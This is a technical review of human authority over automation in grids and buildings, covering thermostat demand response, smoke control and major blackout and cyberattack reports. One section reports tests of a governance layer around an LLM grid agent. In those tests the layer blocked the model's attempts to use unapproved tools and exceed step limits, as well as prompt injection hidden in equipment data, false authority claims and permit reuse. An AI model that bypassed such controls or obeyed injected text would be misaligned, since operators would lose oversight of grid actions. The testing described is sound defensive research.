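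Picault and Goubet propose a workflow in which one agent drafts a plan for a study, a person approves it, and other agents carry it out. The person checks again before each new round of work. The interface can export the study as an ordinary program so that others can repeat it. In preliminary tests, an agent completed a contingency analysis on standard test grids and on full-size models of RTE's grid. Picault and Goubet give no success rates, and they plan to test the system with RTE staff.

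Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, report much more detailed tests of a prototype for the Greek transmission grid. The operator types a question, and the language model selects one of nine analysis tools and fills in the details, such as the date. A separate program, the governance layer, stands between the model and the tools. It enforces four rules:

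- The model can use only tools on an approved list.
- It can take no more than a set number of steps per request, normally five.
- Actions with side effects require the operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer must come from a tool's results or the checked details of the request.

To enforce the last rule, the layer gives each result a label, such as F1. The model writes the label in its answer, and the layer replaces it with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results.

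When an action needs approval, the layer creates a single-use permit for one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of inputs. The operator has to press a button to use it, so nobody can grant approval by typing that a supervisor has agreed. The permit expires after five minutes by default. If the operator does not respond, the action does not run, whereas with a veto window it would. That default is sensible here because the three actions that need approval, a simulation of line failures and two forecasting runs, do not operate grid equipment.

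### What the tests found

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times each, 590 runs in total, with a language model small enough to run on their own workstation. The tasks included ordinary questions, impossible requests, missing data, broken services and attacks. The model chose the right tool with the right inputs in 96.5 percent of the ordinary runs and succeeded in 93.7 percent of all runs. The four rules held in every run. The model tried to use an unapproved tool 15 times, and the layer blocked every attempt.

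They then ran the tasks three times with each of four models, 1,416 runs in total. Success rates ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 percent, but again no run broke a rule. If none of $n$ independent runs breaks a rule, a simple lower limit for the true share of runs that break no rule, at 95 percent confidence, is $0.05^{1/n}$. For 1,416 runs this is 99.8 percent. The researchers note that repeated runs of similar tasks are not independent samples of real control-room work, so the figure applies only to this set of tests.

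Switching off the safeguards showed what each one did:

| Safeguard removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Check of the request's inputs | 18 of 36 faulty requests went through |
| List of approved tools | All 9 attempts to use other tools got past the layer |
| Operator's approval | All 45 actions that needed approval ran without it |
| Limit of five steps | 33 of 78 runs exceeded it, one with 14 tool calls |
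| Summaries of results and check of numbers in answers | 9 of 132 answers contained unsupported figures |

With the whole layer removed, the same model still chose the right tool in 95.2 percent of the ordinary runs, but only 39.2 percent of its answers had numbers that the results fully supported. This is strong evidence for having the layer supply the numbers. The result for approval is less informative, because an action that no longer needs approval will run without it.

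The attacks included instructions hidden in descriptions of grid equipment, false claims of authority and attempts to reuse an old permit. The layer blocked all of them. But the tests of corrupted measurements used only missing or implausible values. A slow, believable drift like the one in the falsified pressuriser reading would pass through with the correct source label, even though the value was wrong. The rule guarantees where a number came from, but operators still need the physical checks described earlier to know whether it is true.

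The model's own mistakes are also hard to notice. In 11 of the 310 ordinary runs, it answered a slightly different question from the one asked, for example giving solar output instead of wind or using the wrong day. At that rate, an operator who asks 60 questions in a shift would get about two such answers. Operators can catch the error by checking the source and inputs named in each answer, but in a hurry they may look only at the number.

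The approval step raises the same concern. In three runs, the model proposed simulating the failure of one line when the request had named two. A person might have noticed, but a test script stood in for the operator and pressed the approval button. The tests show that the model cannot bypass approval, but not how well people would use the approval step. Mylonas and colleagues next plan to measure whether operators in a control-room simulation notice answers from the wrong source.

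The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request. A typical answer took about two seconds with one user and seven seconds with eight, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using such a tool for studies. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in power systems and three other fields, and lists inadequate human oversight among the gaps that recur in all four.

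### What operators say

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports 15 responses to a questionnaire sent to grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that a less predictable grid requires more active balancing. They considered automation essential but worried about stress, the skills they would need and the reliability of automation. Earlier experiences with too many tools and outdated systems had made them hesitant about new tools.

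Svensson (2025) writes in *Being in Control*, a thesis based on interviews and a questionnaire, that operators' work has moved from monitoring towards action, but that more automation could make it passive again and leave them less prepared for failures. For example, Nordic grid companies have mostly activated one type of reserve power by telephone and are now automating this. Automation will save operators many calls, but they will lose regular practice in a task they may have to do by hand when the automation fails. Svensson recommends recurrent training in manual operation and expects operators to need more knowledge of software.

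Fifteen answers are enough to identify concerns but too few to measure how common they are. If 10 of 15 randomly chosen operators held a view, the true share could be anywhere from about 38 to 88 percent. Up to 18 percent of all operators could hold a view that none of the 15 held, by the formula Mylonas and colleagues used. People who answer a questionnaire are also not a random sample, since those with strong opinions may be more likely to respond.

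Self-reports have a different limitation, which a larger sample would not remove. Operators know which tools annoy them and which tasks have grown, but they may misjudge how they would perform in an emergency. The simulator experiments described earlier found similar gaps between what people said and what they did. A company should therefore use a questionnaire to decide what to test, then test it in a simulator. Self-reports are also more convincing when another method agrees with them. For example, Koster watched operators piece together information about a single overload from several programs, which supports the complaint about too many tools.

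In interviews in 2016, dispatchers said that they lack time to look for signs of a cyberattack when they first respond to a problem. The nuclear crews that Nystad describes gave a similar account. During the overload at TenneT, a plant that had declared zero output was delivering 70 megawatts. This mismatch could have been a sign of false data, but the operator likewise investigated it only after relieving the line. That order of work was reasonable, so a warning about suspect readings has to reach operators before they choose a remedy, without their having to search for it.

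## Buildings: what field records show about human overrides

Grid companies rarely publish how often their operators reject an automatic decision. Utilities that adjust home thermostats remotely have much better records, because a connected thermostat logs whether somebody changed it back. These logs cover thousands of people in their own homes during hot weather. But overriding a thermostat is a simpler decision than a grid operator's. People usually do it because they are too hot, not because they have found a mistake in the controller's logic.

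### How a request reaches a thermostat

When electricity runs short, a utility can reward customers for using less for a few hours, an arrangement called demand response. The fact-checking site PolitiFact notes that US companies have adjusted thermostats for this purpose for at least two decades, at first by radio paging and now over the internet. Under Google's agreement for Nest thermostat owners, the utility notifies Google, whose servers then change the thermostat's set point. The programme may raise the set point by a few degrees, or switch the air conditioner off and on, for example every 15 minutes.

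Other companies can act as intermediaries between the utility and the thermostat manufacturer. In *Beyond Automation*, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues (2026) report tests in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025. Their software turned electricity prices into a daily schedule and sent it to the manufacturers' servers, which relayed it to the thermostats. With one of the two brands, the company running the programme could block overrides, but the researchers left that feature off.

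An occupant can normally opt out by adjusting the thermostat or using an app. A thermostat may also fail to take part because it is in the wrong mode or has lost its Wi-Fi connection. Bourg and colleagues counted these cases separately from opt-outs. An opt-out may not be a human decision, because a smart-home program can also change the set point.

In a large building, the request usually goes to the building automation system or to the facilities manager, who decides whether the building will take part. The system then runs a routine that staff have prepared, such as raising every set point by two degrees. Office workers may have no thermostat of their own, so they can only complain to the manager.

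### How often people refuse

The most useful study is Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021), *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*. It covers 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. The overall override rate was 12.9 percent, and the utilities lost a similar share of the demand reduction they had expected because of overrides.

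Other reported override rates are higher. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found that users overrode 35 percent of events in data donated by ecobee thermostat owners. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of up to 30 percent of households. These rates come from different programmes and populations, so they give a plausible range but don't establish a trend.

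Bourg and colleagues point out that utilities also affect their own figures by routinely removing customers who opt out often, which makes the remaining customers look more willing than the general public. A grid company that counted each override against the operator would distort its records in a similar way.

Comfort is a leading reason for overrides, but people also want to control their expenses, the timing of activities at home, and their surroundings. Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended strongly on how often people normally changed their thermostats. Some overrides are therefore probably habitual and would have happened without any event.

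### Temperature, duration and notice

Sarran and colleagues also list outdoor temperature, event length and previous experience of demand response among the main influences. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, a study of about 5,000 US households, identifies temperature, past overrides and housing type.

In the Californian tests, the opt-out rate stayed about the same as the temperature rose. More thermostats completed the event, because fewer rejected the signal, and each home saved more power. But above 110°F (43°C) the savings began to shrink, probably because air conditioners had to restart partway through the event to hold the higher set point. Grid emergencies tend to occur in extreme heat, so utilities may get less relief than they expect even if no one opts out.

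The length of an event matters because discomfort builds up. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) used data from 27,764 thermostats to model how long people waited before overriding a change. People who moved the set point by 2°F waited about 30 minutes on average, and those who moved it by 8°F waited about 15. Larger corrections presumably reflect greater discomfort. Many of the people who override a three-hour event will therefore do so early.

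Utilities often cool homes beforehand to delay this discomfort. Earlier evaluations claimed that precooling reduces opt-outs, but Bourg and colleagues found slightly more opt-outs on days with precooling than on days without it. Participants said they noticed the larger swing in temperature. Because the study covered only 63 homes, its result justifies testing precooling properly but not yet abandoning it.

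The evidence on *advance notice* is weak. Bourg and colleagues e-mailed participants a week before each test period, and the manufacturers' apps announced each event, so the study had no comparison group without notice. None of the interviewed users of one brand had seen the announcements in the app or on the thermostat. Notice can also backfire, because people who expect an event may cool or heat their homes heavily just before it.

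Too many notifications do seem to cause problems. In spring 2025, Bourg and colleagues changed the set point every hour to follow prices, and participants received up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed all the changes on any test day. The researchers attribute this to notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction, but they did not test the notifications separately from the more frequent changes.

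### Planning around refusals

A utility can allow for refusals by enrolling more homes. If a share $r$ of the expected reduction disappears through overrides, it needs

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

times as many homes. At 12.9 percent this means about 15 percent more homes, and at 35 percent about 54 percent more.

This works as long as the override rate is predictable. If 22,000 households each decided independently, with a 12.9 percent chance of refusing, the share that refused would nearly always fall within half a percentage point of that figure. But neighbours feel the same heat and receive the same messages, so their decisions are linked and the share can vary more. The spring 2025 test shows that a single design change can affect almost everyone at once.

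A South Dakota regulator asked Xcel Energy, a utility that serves several US states, whether all its customers could opt out together. In Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), the company replied that they could opt out of ordinary events, but not of those the regional grid operator required.

### The Colorado lockout

Xcel used this power in Colorado in August 2022. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, 22,000 customers in its AC Rewards programme lost control of their thermostats for several hours when it was over 90°F (32°C) outside. One household's thermostat was locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Xcel said that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

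Customers had received $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan utilities say their customers will control their own thermostats* quotes Xcel's website as saying that customers could opt out of events "at any time", but that a rare system emergency might cause an event they could not override. Xcel had not used this exception in the programme's six years. Customers had therefore learned from experience that the override always worked, and one told Denver7 that he had no idea the company could lock him out.

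Xcel Energy's *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* define the exception more precisely for that state. The company may impose a mandatory event only after an official alert that the grid can no longer meet customers' expected needs, and it promises to notify customers by e-mail. Authority shifts under a stated condition, as in Inagaki's adaptive automation, but the household cannot observe that condition and may learn of the shift only when the thermostat stops responding.

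Complaints followed. One man told Denver7 that his thermostat had been locked even though he had never joined the programme. A woman in Greeley, whose home had reached 80°F, thought her air conditioner was broken and paid $99 for a service call. She was not in AC Rewards either, but had joined an older Xcel programme a decade earlier. An Xcel vice president agreed the company should communicate better and said more events were possible if the heat continued.

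Xcel Energy's enrolment figures do not show whether the lockout drove people away. The *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) counts more than 6,300 new participants from January to September, but most of that period came before the lockout, and the update does not report how many people left.

The lockout probably saved little more power than an event that people could refuse. Earlier Californian evaluations found an average reduction of 0.54 kilowatts per home, which would be about 12 megawatts for 22,000 homes. If overrides would have reduced that by 12.9 percent, the lockout preserved about 1.5 megawatts. If they would have reduced it by 35 percent, it preserved about 4 megawatts. At the lower rate, Xcel could have made up the difference with about 3,300 more homes, roughly half the number it enrolled in those nine months. However, Colorado's homes may differ from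 California's, and refusals might have risen sharply that afternoon.

The lock also kept occupants from acting on information the utility lacked. An override may mean that someone is merely uncomfortable, or that a baby or a sick person is at home, and only the occupant knows which. A softer lock could let people override after a second confirmation, much as Inagaki and Sheridan's stiffened steering wheel lets a determined driver change lanes. At a minimum, the lock could exempt homes above a set indoor temperature.

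In August 2025, when heat again coincided with a power plant outage, Xcel Energy (2025) asked customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. Blocked overrides remain a concern. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) reports that AC Rewards stopped a Colorado woman from setting hers below 79°F. A GreaterGrid sign-up page for the programme tells customers they can "opt out of any event, any time", but does not mention the exception that caused the anger in 2022. Such programmes are spreading, and Gearino (2026), in *Smart Thermostats Will Soon Come to the Rescue During Heatwaves*, describes one in Illinois that links home appliances into a "virtual power plant".

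### From advice to control of a cooling plant

Professional operators, by contrast, give up control because following advice takes work. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced software that recommended ways to save energy in data-centre cooling. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned some useful practices from the software, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but told the developers that using it took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its replacement, which controlled the plant directly.

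Every five minutes, the software took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions with low-confidence predictions, then chose the most efficient remaining actions that met the operators' safety limits. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

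If the AI broke a safety limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a jolt. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and their commands overrode the AI's. On the scale of automation described earlier, the operators had moved from level 4 to supervising a controller that acted first.

When operators took over, control passed to the conventional rules that had run such plants before, so nobody had to run the plant by hand. This partly avoids Bainbridge's problem of faded skill, because the operator only has to recognise that something is wrong and press a button. It works as long as the conventional rules can handle the situation and somebody maintains them. A grid company could do the same for voltage control by keeping the old controller ready as a backup to a new one, but it has no equivalent for an unfamiliar overload, where operators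 must rely on their own judgement.

Operators may still find it difficult to decide when to override the AI. One operator was impressed that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. An unusual setting can be an improvement or a mistake, and an operator who has seen several surprising improvements may be slow to suspect a mistake. Fixed limits help because anyone can check whether the water is within its permitted range without following the neural network's calculation.

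Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. They deliberately gave up some savings for safety by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range. They do not say how often operators left AI control, or whether operators did so at the right times. Their account therefore describes an early design well but is weak evidence about how well its human supervision worked.

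### Fire mode

A fire changes the order of authority in a building. Many buildings use their ordinary ventilation fans and dampers to control smoke, so an energy-saving program, a facilities manager and a smoke-control program may all send commands to the same fan. *System Design Parameters*, part of a smoke-control manual based on an older US standard, ranks them:

1. Manual commands from the firefighters' smoke control station.
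2. The automatic smoke-control program.
3. Manual commands from other operator terminals, and ordinary ventilation programs.

Automatic smoke control ranks above a facilities manager's workstation commands in this list, so it cancels them when it starts. Firefighters' commands rank higher still. They can cancel the automatic response from their own panel, and may need to if the fire spreads to another floor.

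BACnet, the building protocol, uses such a ranking. Each controllable output has 16 priority slots, ranked from slot 1 down, and the device follows the highest-ranked slot that contains a command. KMC Controls' *Conquest Smoke Control Manual* assigns life-safety commands to slots 1 and 2. If firefighters order a fan to run in slot 1 while the smoke-control program orders it to stop in slot 2, the fan runs. When the firefighters return their switch to automatic, slot 1 empties and the fan stops.

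When the smoke-control program also clears its own command, the command in the next filled slot takes effect. The facilities manager could have entered that command hours earlier and forgotten it, so staff should check for leftover manual commands before they treat the building as back to normal.

Under Kidde's *Smoke Control System Design Considerations*, even firefighters cannot override devices that protect people, prevent electrical overloads or prevent major damage to the system. The document also allows certain fan switches in locked equipment rooms to be exempt from firefighters' control, provided that using one raises a trouble signal at the building's main control centre. Without that signal, firefighters might not know why a fan was not responding to their commands.

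A building's panel has to be simple because firefighters may be using it for the first time. *Fan override controls*, a section of a city code, requires a clearly labelled switch for each smoke-removal fan. Firefighters must be able to move the switch out of automatic and back without resetting any other part of the life-safety system.

An override that firefighters are authorized to use can still fail at the equipment. Hauf's *Smoke Control* shows a damper whose local temperature sensor defeats the firefighters' override. ACHR News' *How reliable is your smoke control system* quotes code language that requires positive confirmation that manual override works. For a fan, that should mean checking that air moves, since a panel light may confirm only that the command was sent.

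### Different knowledge, different authority

Xcel's lockout took control away from people on the spot, whereas smoke control in fire mode gives it to them. This is partly because the people in each case can know different things.

| Person | Knows best | Usually cannot see | Authority in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant | Comfort and health at home | The state of the grid | Can refuse most events, but not always mandatory ones |
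| Facilities manager | The building's equipment and its limits | The wider grid | Can override comfort and cooling controls, but not smoke control from an ordinary terminal |
| Firefighter | Where the fire is and who needs rescue | Details of the building's equipment | Can override everything except protective devices |
| Grid operator | Power flows and reserves | Conditions inside each home | Can order reductions across a whole region |

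The amount of power affected by one decision differs just as widely between homes and grids. A household that overrides its thermostat takes back about half a kilowatt, so a utility can tolerate thousands of refusals without asking for reasons. A grid operator who cancels a remedial action may leave a line 200 megawatts over its limit, and other operators' decisions will not offset the mistake. Override rates from homes therefore cannot predict how often grid operators would refuse a controller, or how often they would be right.

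The experience of being refused an override may carry over better to grid operators. Colorado's customers had agreed in writing that overrides could be refused, but after six years of being able to override, they assumed they always could. Grid operators who have always been able to cancel a controller's actions could make the same assumption, so a company whose controller has a mode that ignores their commands should let them experience it in a simulator before an emergency.

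## Accident and attack reports: what operators could do in real emergencies

After a large blackout or a damaging attack, investigators reconstruct events from control-system logs, recorded telephone calls and interviews. Their reports describe experienced operators working under real pressure on their own grid, conditions that contests and simulators can only imitate. The reports also cover practical details that determine whether an operator's authority is of any use, such as which equipment someone had to switch by hand.

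### Ohio, 2003: the alarms stop

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio company that supplied the Cleveland and Akron area. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls, and operators receive no further alarms |
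| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | A fourth line trips, and the failure spreads beyond northern Ohio |
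| 16:10–16:12 | The north-eastern grid breaks into separate islands |

The first three lines lost were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded by that standard. Each hit a tree that had grown too tall, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The operators could still look up the position of any breaker, but without an alarm they had no reason to. Some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts on the wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew straight lines at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

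People outside the control room noticed signs of trouble and called. AEP, a neighbouring company, telephoned three times between 14:35 and 15:45, and a nuclear plant called about what looked like line trips nearby. When AEP reported that a line had briefly tripped at 14:27, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because it did not match the operator's own screens. The air traffic controllers in Nystad's exercise similarly explained away early oddities.

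The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second view of the grid. It received the breaker signals, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. Its state estimator also produced no usable results from 15:05 to 15:41, because nobody had updated it to show an outage on a different line. Two control rooms had therefore lost their overview at the same time for separate reasons. NERC's reassuring figures for 2018–2020 are little help in judging the risk of such a coincidence.

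FirstEnergy's computer staff had received automatic messages when the servers failed but did not tell the control room. After the restart, they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. When the operators reported the problem, both groups discussed a complete restart of the system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the restart would have left them with even less information for a while.

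NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm program. The Task Force's times give a similar figure, 88 minutes. The interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, criticised FirstEnergy for having no procedure to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked.

A cheap remedy would be to send a test alarm every five minutes and have a separate device sound if the test fails to arrive. In Ohio, this would have exposed the alarm failure by about 14:20, 45 minutes before the first of the three lines was lost. Under the European Union's present rule, FirstEnergy would have qualified for an emergency state at 14:44, after 30 minutes without the tool, but the rule helps only if someone knows that the tool has failed.

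### Authority to disconnect customers

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and the duty to disconnect customers if grid conditions required it, but none of them did. AEP, which could see an overload developing on the third line, asked for a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power transfers. Such cuts normally take 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the third line tripped less than ten minutes after the second. The Task Force calculated that the cut would have achieved little anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

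Investigators then modelled what would have happened if FirstEnergy had disconnected customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. Cutting 500 megawatts would have reduced the load on the third line from 91 to 87 percent of its emergency rating, and cutting 1,000 would have reduced it to 81 percent. This might not have saved that line, which had already touched the tree twice, but it would have kept the fourth line in service, whose loss started the wider cascade. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout this way.

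The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. Measured only by the amount of power, disconnecting 1,000 megawatts was worthwhile if the chance of such a blackout exceeded

$$\frac{1{,}000}{61{,}800} \approx 1.6\%$$

or about one in sixty-two. The operators had no way to judge whether they had passed that threshold. They had not run a contingency analysis, and the modelled remedy had to come before 15:41, a minute before they reported the alarm failure. Their authority was sufficient on paper, but they did not know that they needed to use it.

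Automation did little to make up for this. Northern Ohio had few automatic safeguards apart from relays in some places that disconnected customers when frequency fell. Some other regions also had relays that responded to low voltage. These can act in conditions like those in Ohio even if operators are unaware of the danger.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: how much warning there was

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, convened a panel of 49 experts. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe driven by excessive voltage.

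How long the operators had depends on what counts as a warning:

| Sign | Time before the collapse at 12:33:24 |
|---|---|
| Voltage begins to vary more strongly (10:30) | About 2 hours |
| First oscillation (12:03) | 30 minutes |
| Second oscillation (12:19) | 14 minutes |
| Voltage begins to rise quickly (12:32:00) | 84 seconds |
| First large group of generators disconnects (12:32:57) | 27 seconds |

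The morning's variations stayed within operating limits, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The oscillations also met none of Europe's criteria for a reportable incident, according to an extract from the panel's report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Even during the final surge, voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its reference value for only 16 seconds, and it must stay there for more than 30 seconds to count as a voltage incident.

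An alarm at the official voltage limit would not have helped much either. Spain allowed its main grid, nominally at 400 kilovolts, to reach 435 at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, and some had settings that disconnected them earlier. Bialek (2026) notes in *Iberian blackout* that generators were already disconnecting while the main grid was still below 435. To give useful notice, an alarm would have had to respond to the shrinking margin or to how fast the voltage was rising.

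### How the remedy for oscillations raised the voltage

In an oscillation, power and voltage swing back and forth, somewhat as if springs connected distant generators. Bialek attributes the first to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second was a familiar swing between the Iberian Peninsula and eastern Europe. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol and reduced Spain's exports to France, reconnected lines inside Spain, and changed the operating mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

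The connection is reactive power, which surges back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Producing it raises voltage and absorbing it lowers voltage. A line does both at once, and its net production is roughly

$$Q \approx bV^2 - xI^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, and $b$ and $x$ are properties of the line. Lower current means less absorption, so a lightly loaded line pushes voltage up.

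Suppose two identical lines share a load, and each produces 60 megavars of reactive power and absorbs 40. Together they add 40 megavars to the grid. If an operator connects a third identical line, the current in each line falls by a third, and each absorbs only about 18 megavars. The three lines now add about 127 megavars, more than three times as much, although customers use the same amount of power.

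Bialek counts ten reconnected lines on 28 April. The export cut further reduced the flow on lines across Spain. The voltage dipped at times during the oscillations, so operators switched off some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Each step was reasonable for the problem operators faced, and the voltage was still within its operating range afterwards, but the grid had less room for the next disturbance.

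Operators could not see this loss of room directly because, according to pv magazine, they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators supplied. A tool that recommends reconnecting a line should therefore show the effect on voltage as well as on the oscillation. GridOptions rates plans by line loading and switching, which would not reveal the effect on voltage.

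### Why manual voltage control was too slow

From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less as they cut back, and the voltage rose. Smaller wind and solar units, including rooftop panels that the grid company could not observe, also began to disconnect.

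Then a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected, followed within two seconds by another 928 megawatts across several regions. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and triggered further losses.

The controls that might have broken this circle differed in how much they depended on people:

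| Voltage control | How it worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Operators switched them manually | About 58 percent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time |
| Transformer tap changers | Automatic, with deliberate delays | They responded too slowly |
| Conventional power plants | Automatic regulators | Only ten plants provided this service, few of them in the south, and several fell short of requirements |
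| Wind and solar plants | Fixed ratio to output | Their absorption dropped when the grid needed it most |

Connecting reactors had helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32. After that, an operator had 57 seconds before the Granada trip to notice the voltage rising, choose a reactor and connect it. If each reactor took half a minute, one person could have connected one or two at most.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid company, argues that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous control that power plants should have provided. The company has an interest in this conclusion, and in April 2026 Spain's regulator opened a probe into alleged infringements by it and several power companies. Its technical point is still sound, because a reactor can only be switched on or off, while a power plant's regulator can adjust smoothly. The panel found fault with both.

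The automatic defence plans also failed. As frequency fell, relays in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers as designed. According to Bialek, this removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and further reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose again. The automation was fast enough, but engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, not for rising voltage.

### What the panel recommended

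Switching shunt reactors automatically is the panel's clearest recommendation on human control. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the others, several of which also change what operators do:

- Generators should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, instead of keeping a fixed ratio.
- Grid companies should display their remaining reactive power margins in real time.
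- Fast sensors should detect and locate oscillations early enough for corrective action.
- Defence plans should respond to rapid voltage changes as well as to falling frequency.
- Spain should keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, which would restore a margin before generators disconnect.

If shunt reactors switched automatically at thresholds chosen beforehand, operators would supervise the switching (on the loop) instead of doing it themselves (in the loop). This fits Bainbridge's advice for failures that develop within seconds.

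During the oscillations, however, a controller that reacted to every dip might have switched reactors off and on repeatedly. A delay would prevent that, but too long a delay would cause the same problem the tap changers had. Operators would also need to see which reactors the controller had already used, or they might count on capacity that was no longer available.

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, and that more inertia from spinning generators would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. This supports faster and larger voltage control, but does not show that automatic reactors alone would have been enough. The panel's recommendations are voluntary. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a separate ENTSO-E inquiry also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

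### Ukraine, 2015: restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power in the areas of three Ukrainian distribution companies within half an hour. The outages affected about 225,000 customers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity sector's information-sharing centre. At one company, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours from about 15:35.

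The intruders used the companies' own control systems to do this. The operators lost remote control and much of their view of the grid. An investigator quoted by Insurance Journal (2016) said the attackers "sort of blinded them in every way possible." Thousands of calls also jammed one company's call centre, so customers could not report outages and the operators lost a source of information that does not depend on sensors.

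Staff isolated the infected computers and switched to manual operation. Power returned within hours, but operators still lacked full control. Some of the equipment that relayed commands to substations was beyond repair, and a US government report two months later found that the companies were still running their grids under constraints.

The number of people such a recovery needs can be estimated. If $n$ substations each need a visit of $t$ hours, including travel, and the company wants power back within $T$ hours, it needs about

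$$\frac{n\,t}{T}$$

crews. For 30 substations, one hour each and a three-hour limit, that is ten crews. With three crews, the last district would wait ten hours. Remote control lets a company manage with fewer field workers on ordinary days, and the savings are easy to measure. The cost appears only when remote control fails everywhere at once.

SANS and E-ISAC suggest that the companies were attractive targets partly because they could open so many breakers remotely. They also rate the outage as small relative to the whole Ukrainian grid. Their analysis is good evidence that manual restoration worked, but because it draws on public reports rather than a full official inquiry, it gives little detail on how crews and dispatchers coordinated the restoration.

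### Poland, 2025: sites without staff and a plant with them

Attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, distribution companies lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

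CERT Polska reports that losing the output of all 30 sites would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid that day. The local controllers kept working without instructions, which left time for repairs. On a windy night with low demand, however, a grid company may need to reduce output quickly. Substations at these sites typically have no staff, so someone would have to travel to each one.

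The attackers also tried to destroy data at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. Security software detected the destructive program and blocked it without waiting for anyone's approval. Signs of an intruder at the plant went back to March, so people might have stopped the attack months before the software blocked its last stage.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, was less lucky. CERT Polska disclosed this case in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* gives these approximate times:

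| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The intruder becomes active in the plant's network that day |
| 07:00 | The attack hits the control systems; a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down |
| 07:30 | Staff begin to restore the plant |
| 10:10 | The intruder's activity ends |

The intruder set passwords that kept staff from restarting the controllers or changing their programs. The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. The outage was short and no customer lost heat or electricity, which CERT Polska credits to the operators' quick response. Heating networks also store some heat, which probably reduced the effect of the interruption.

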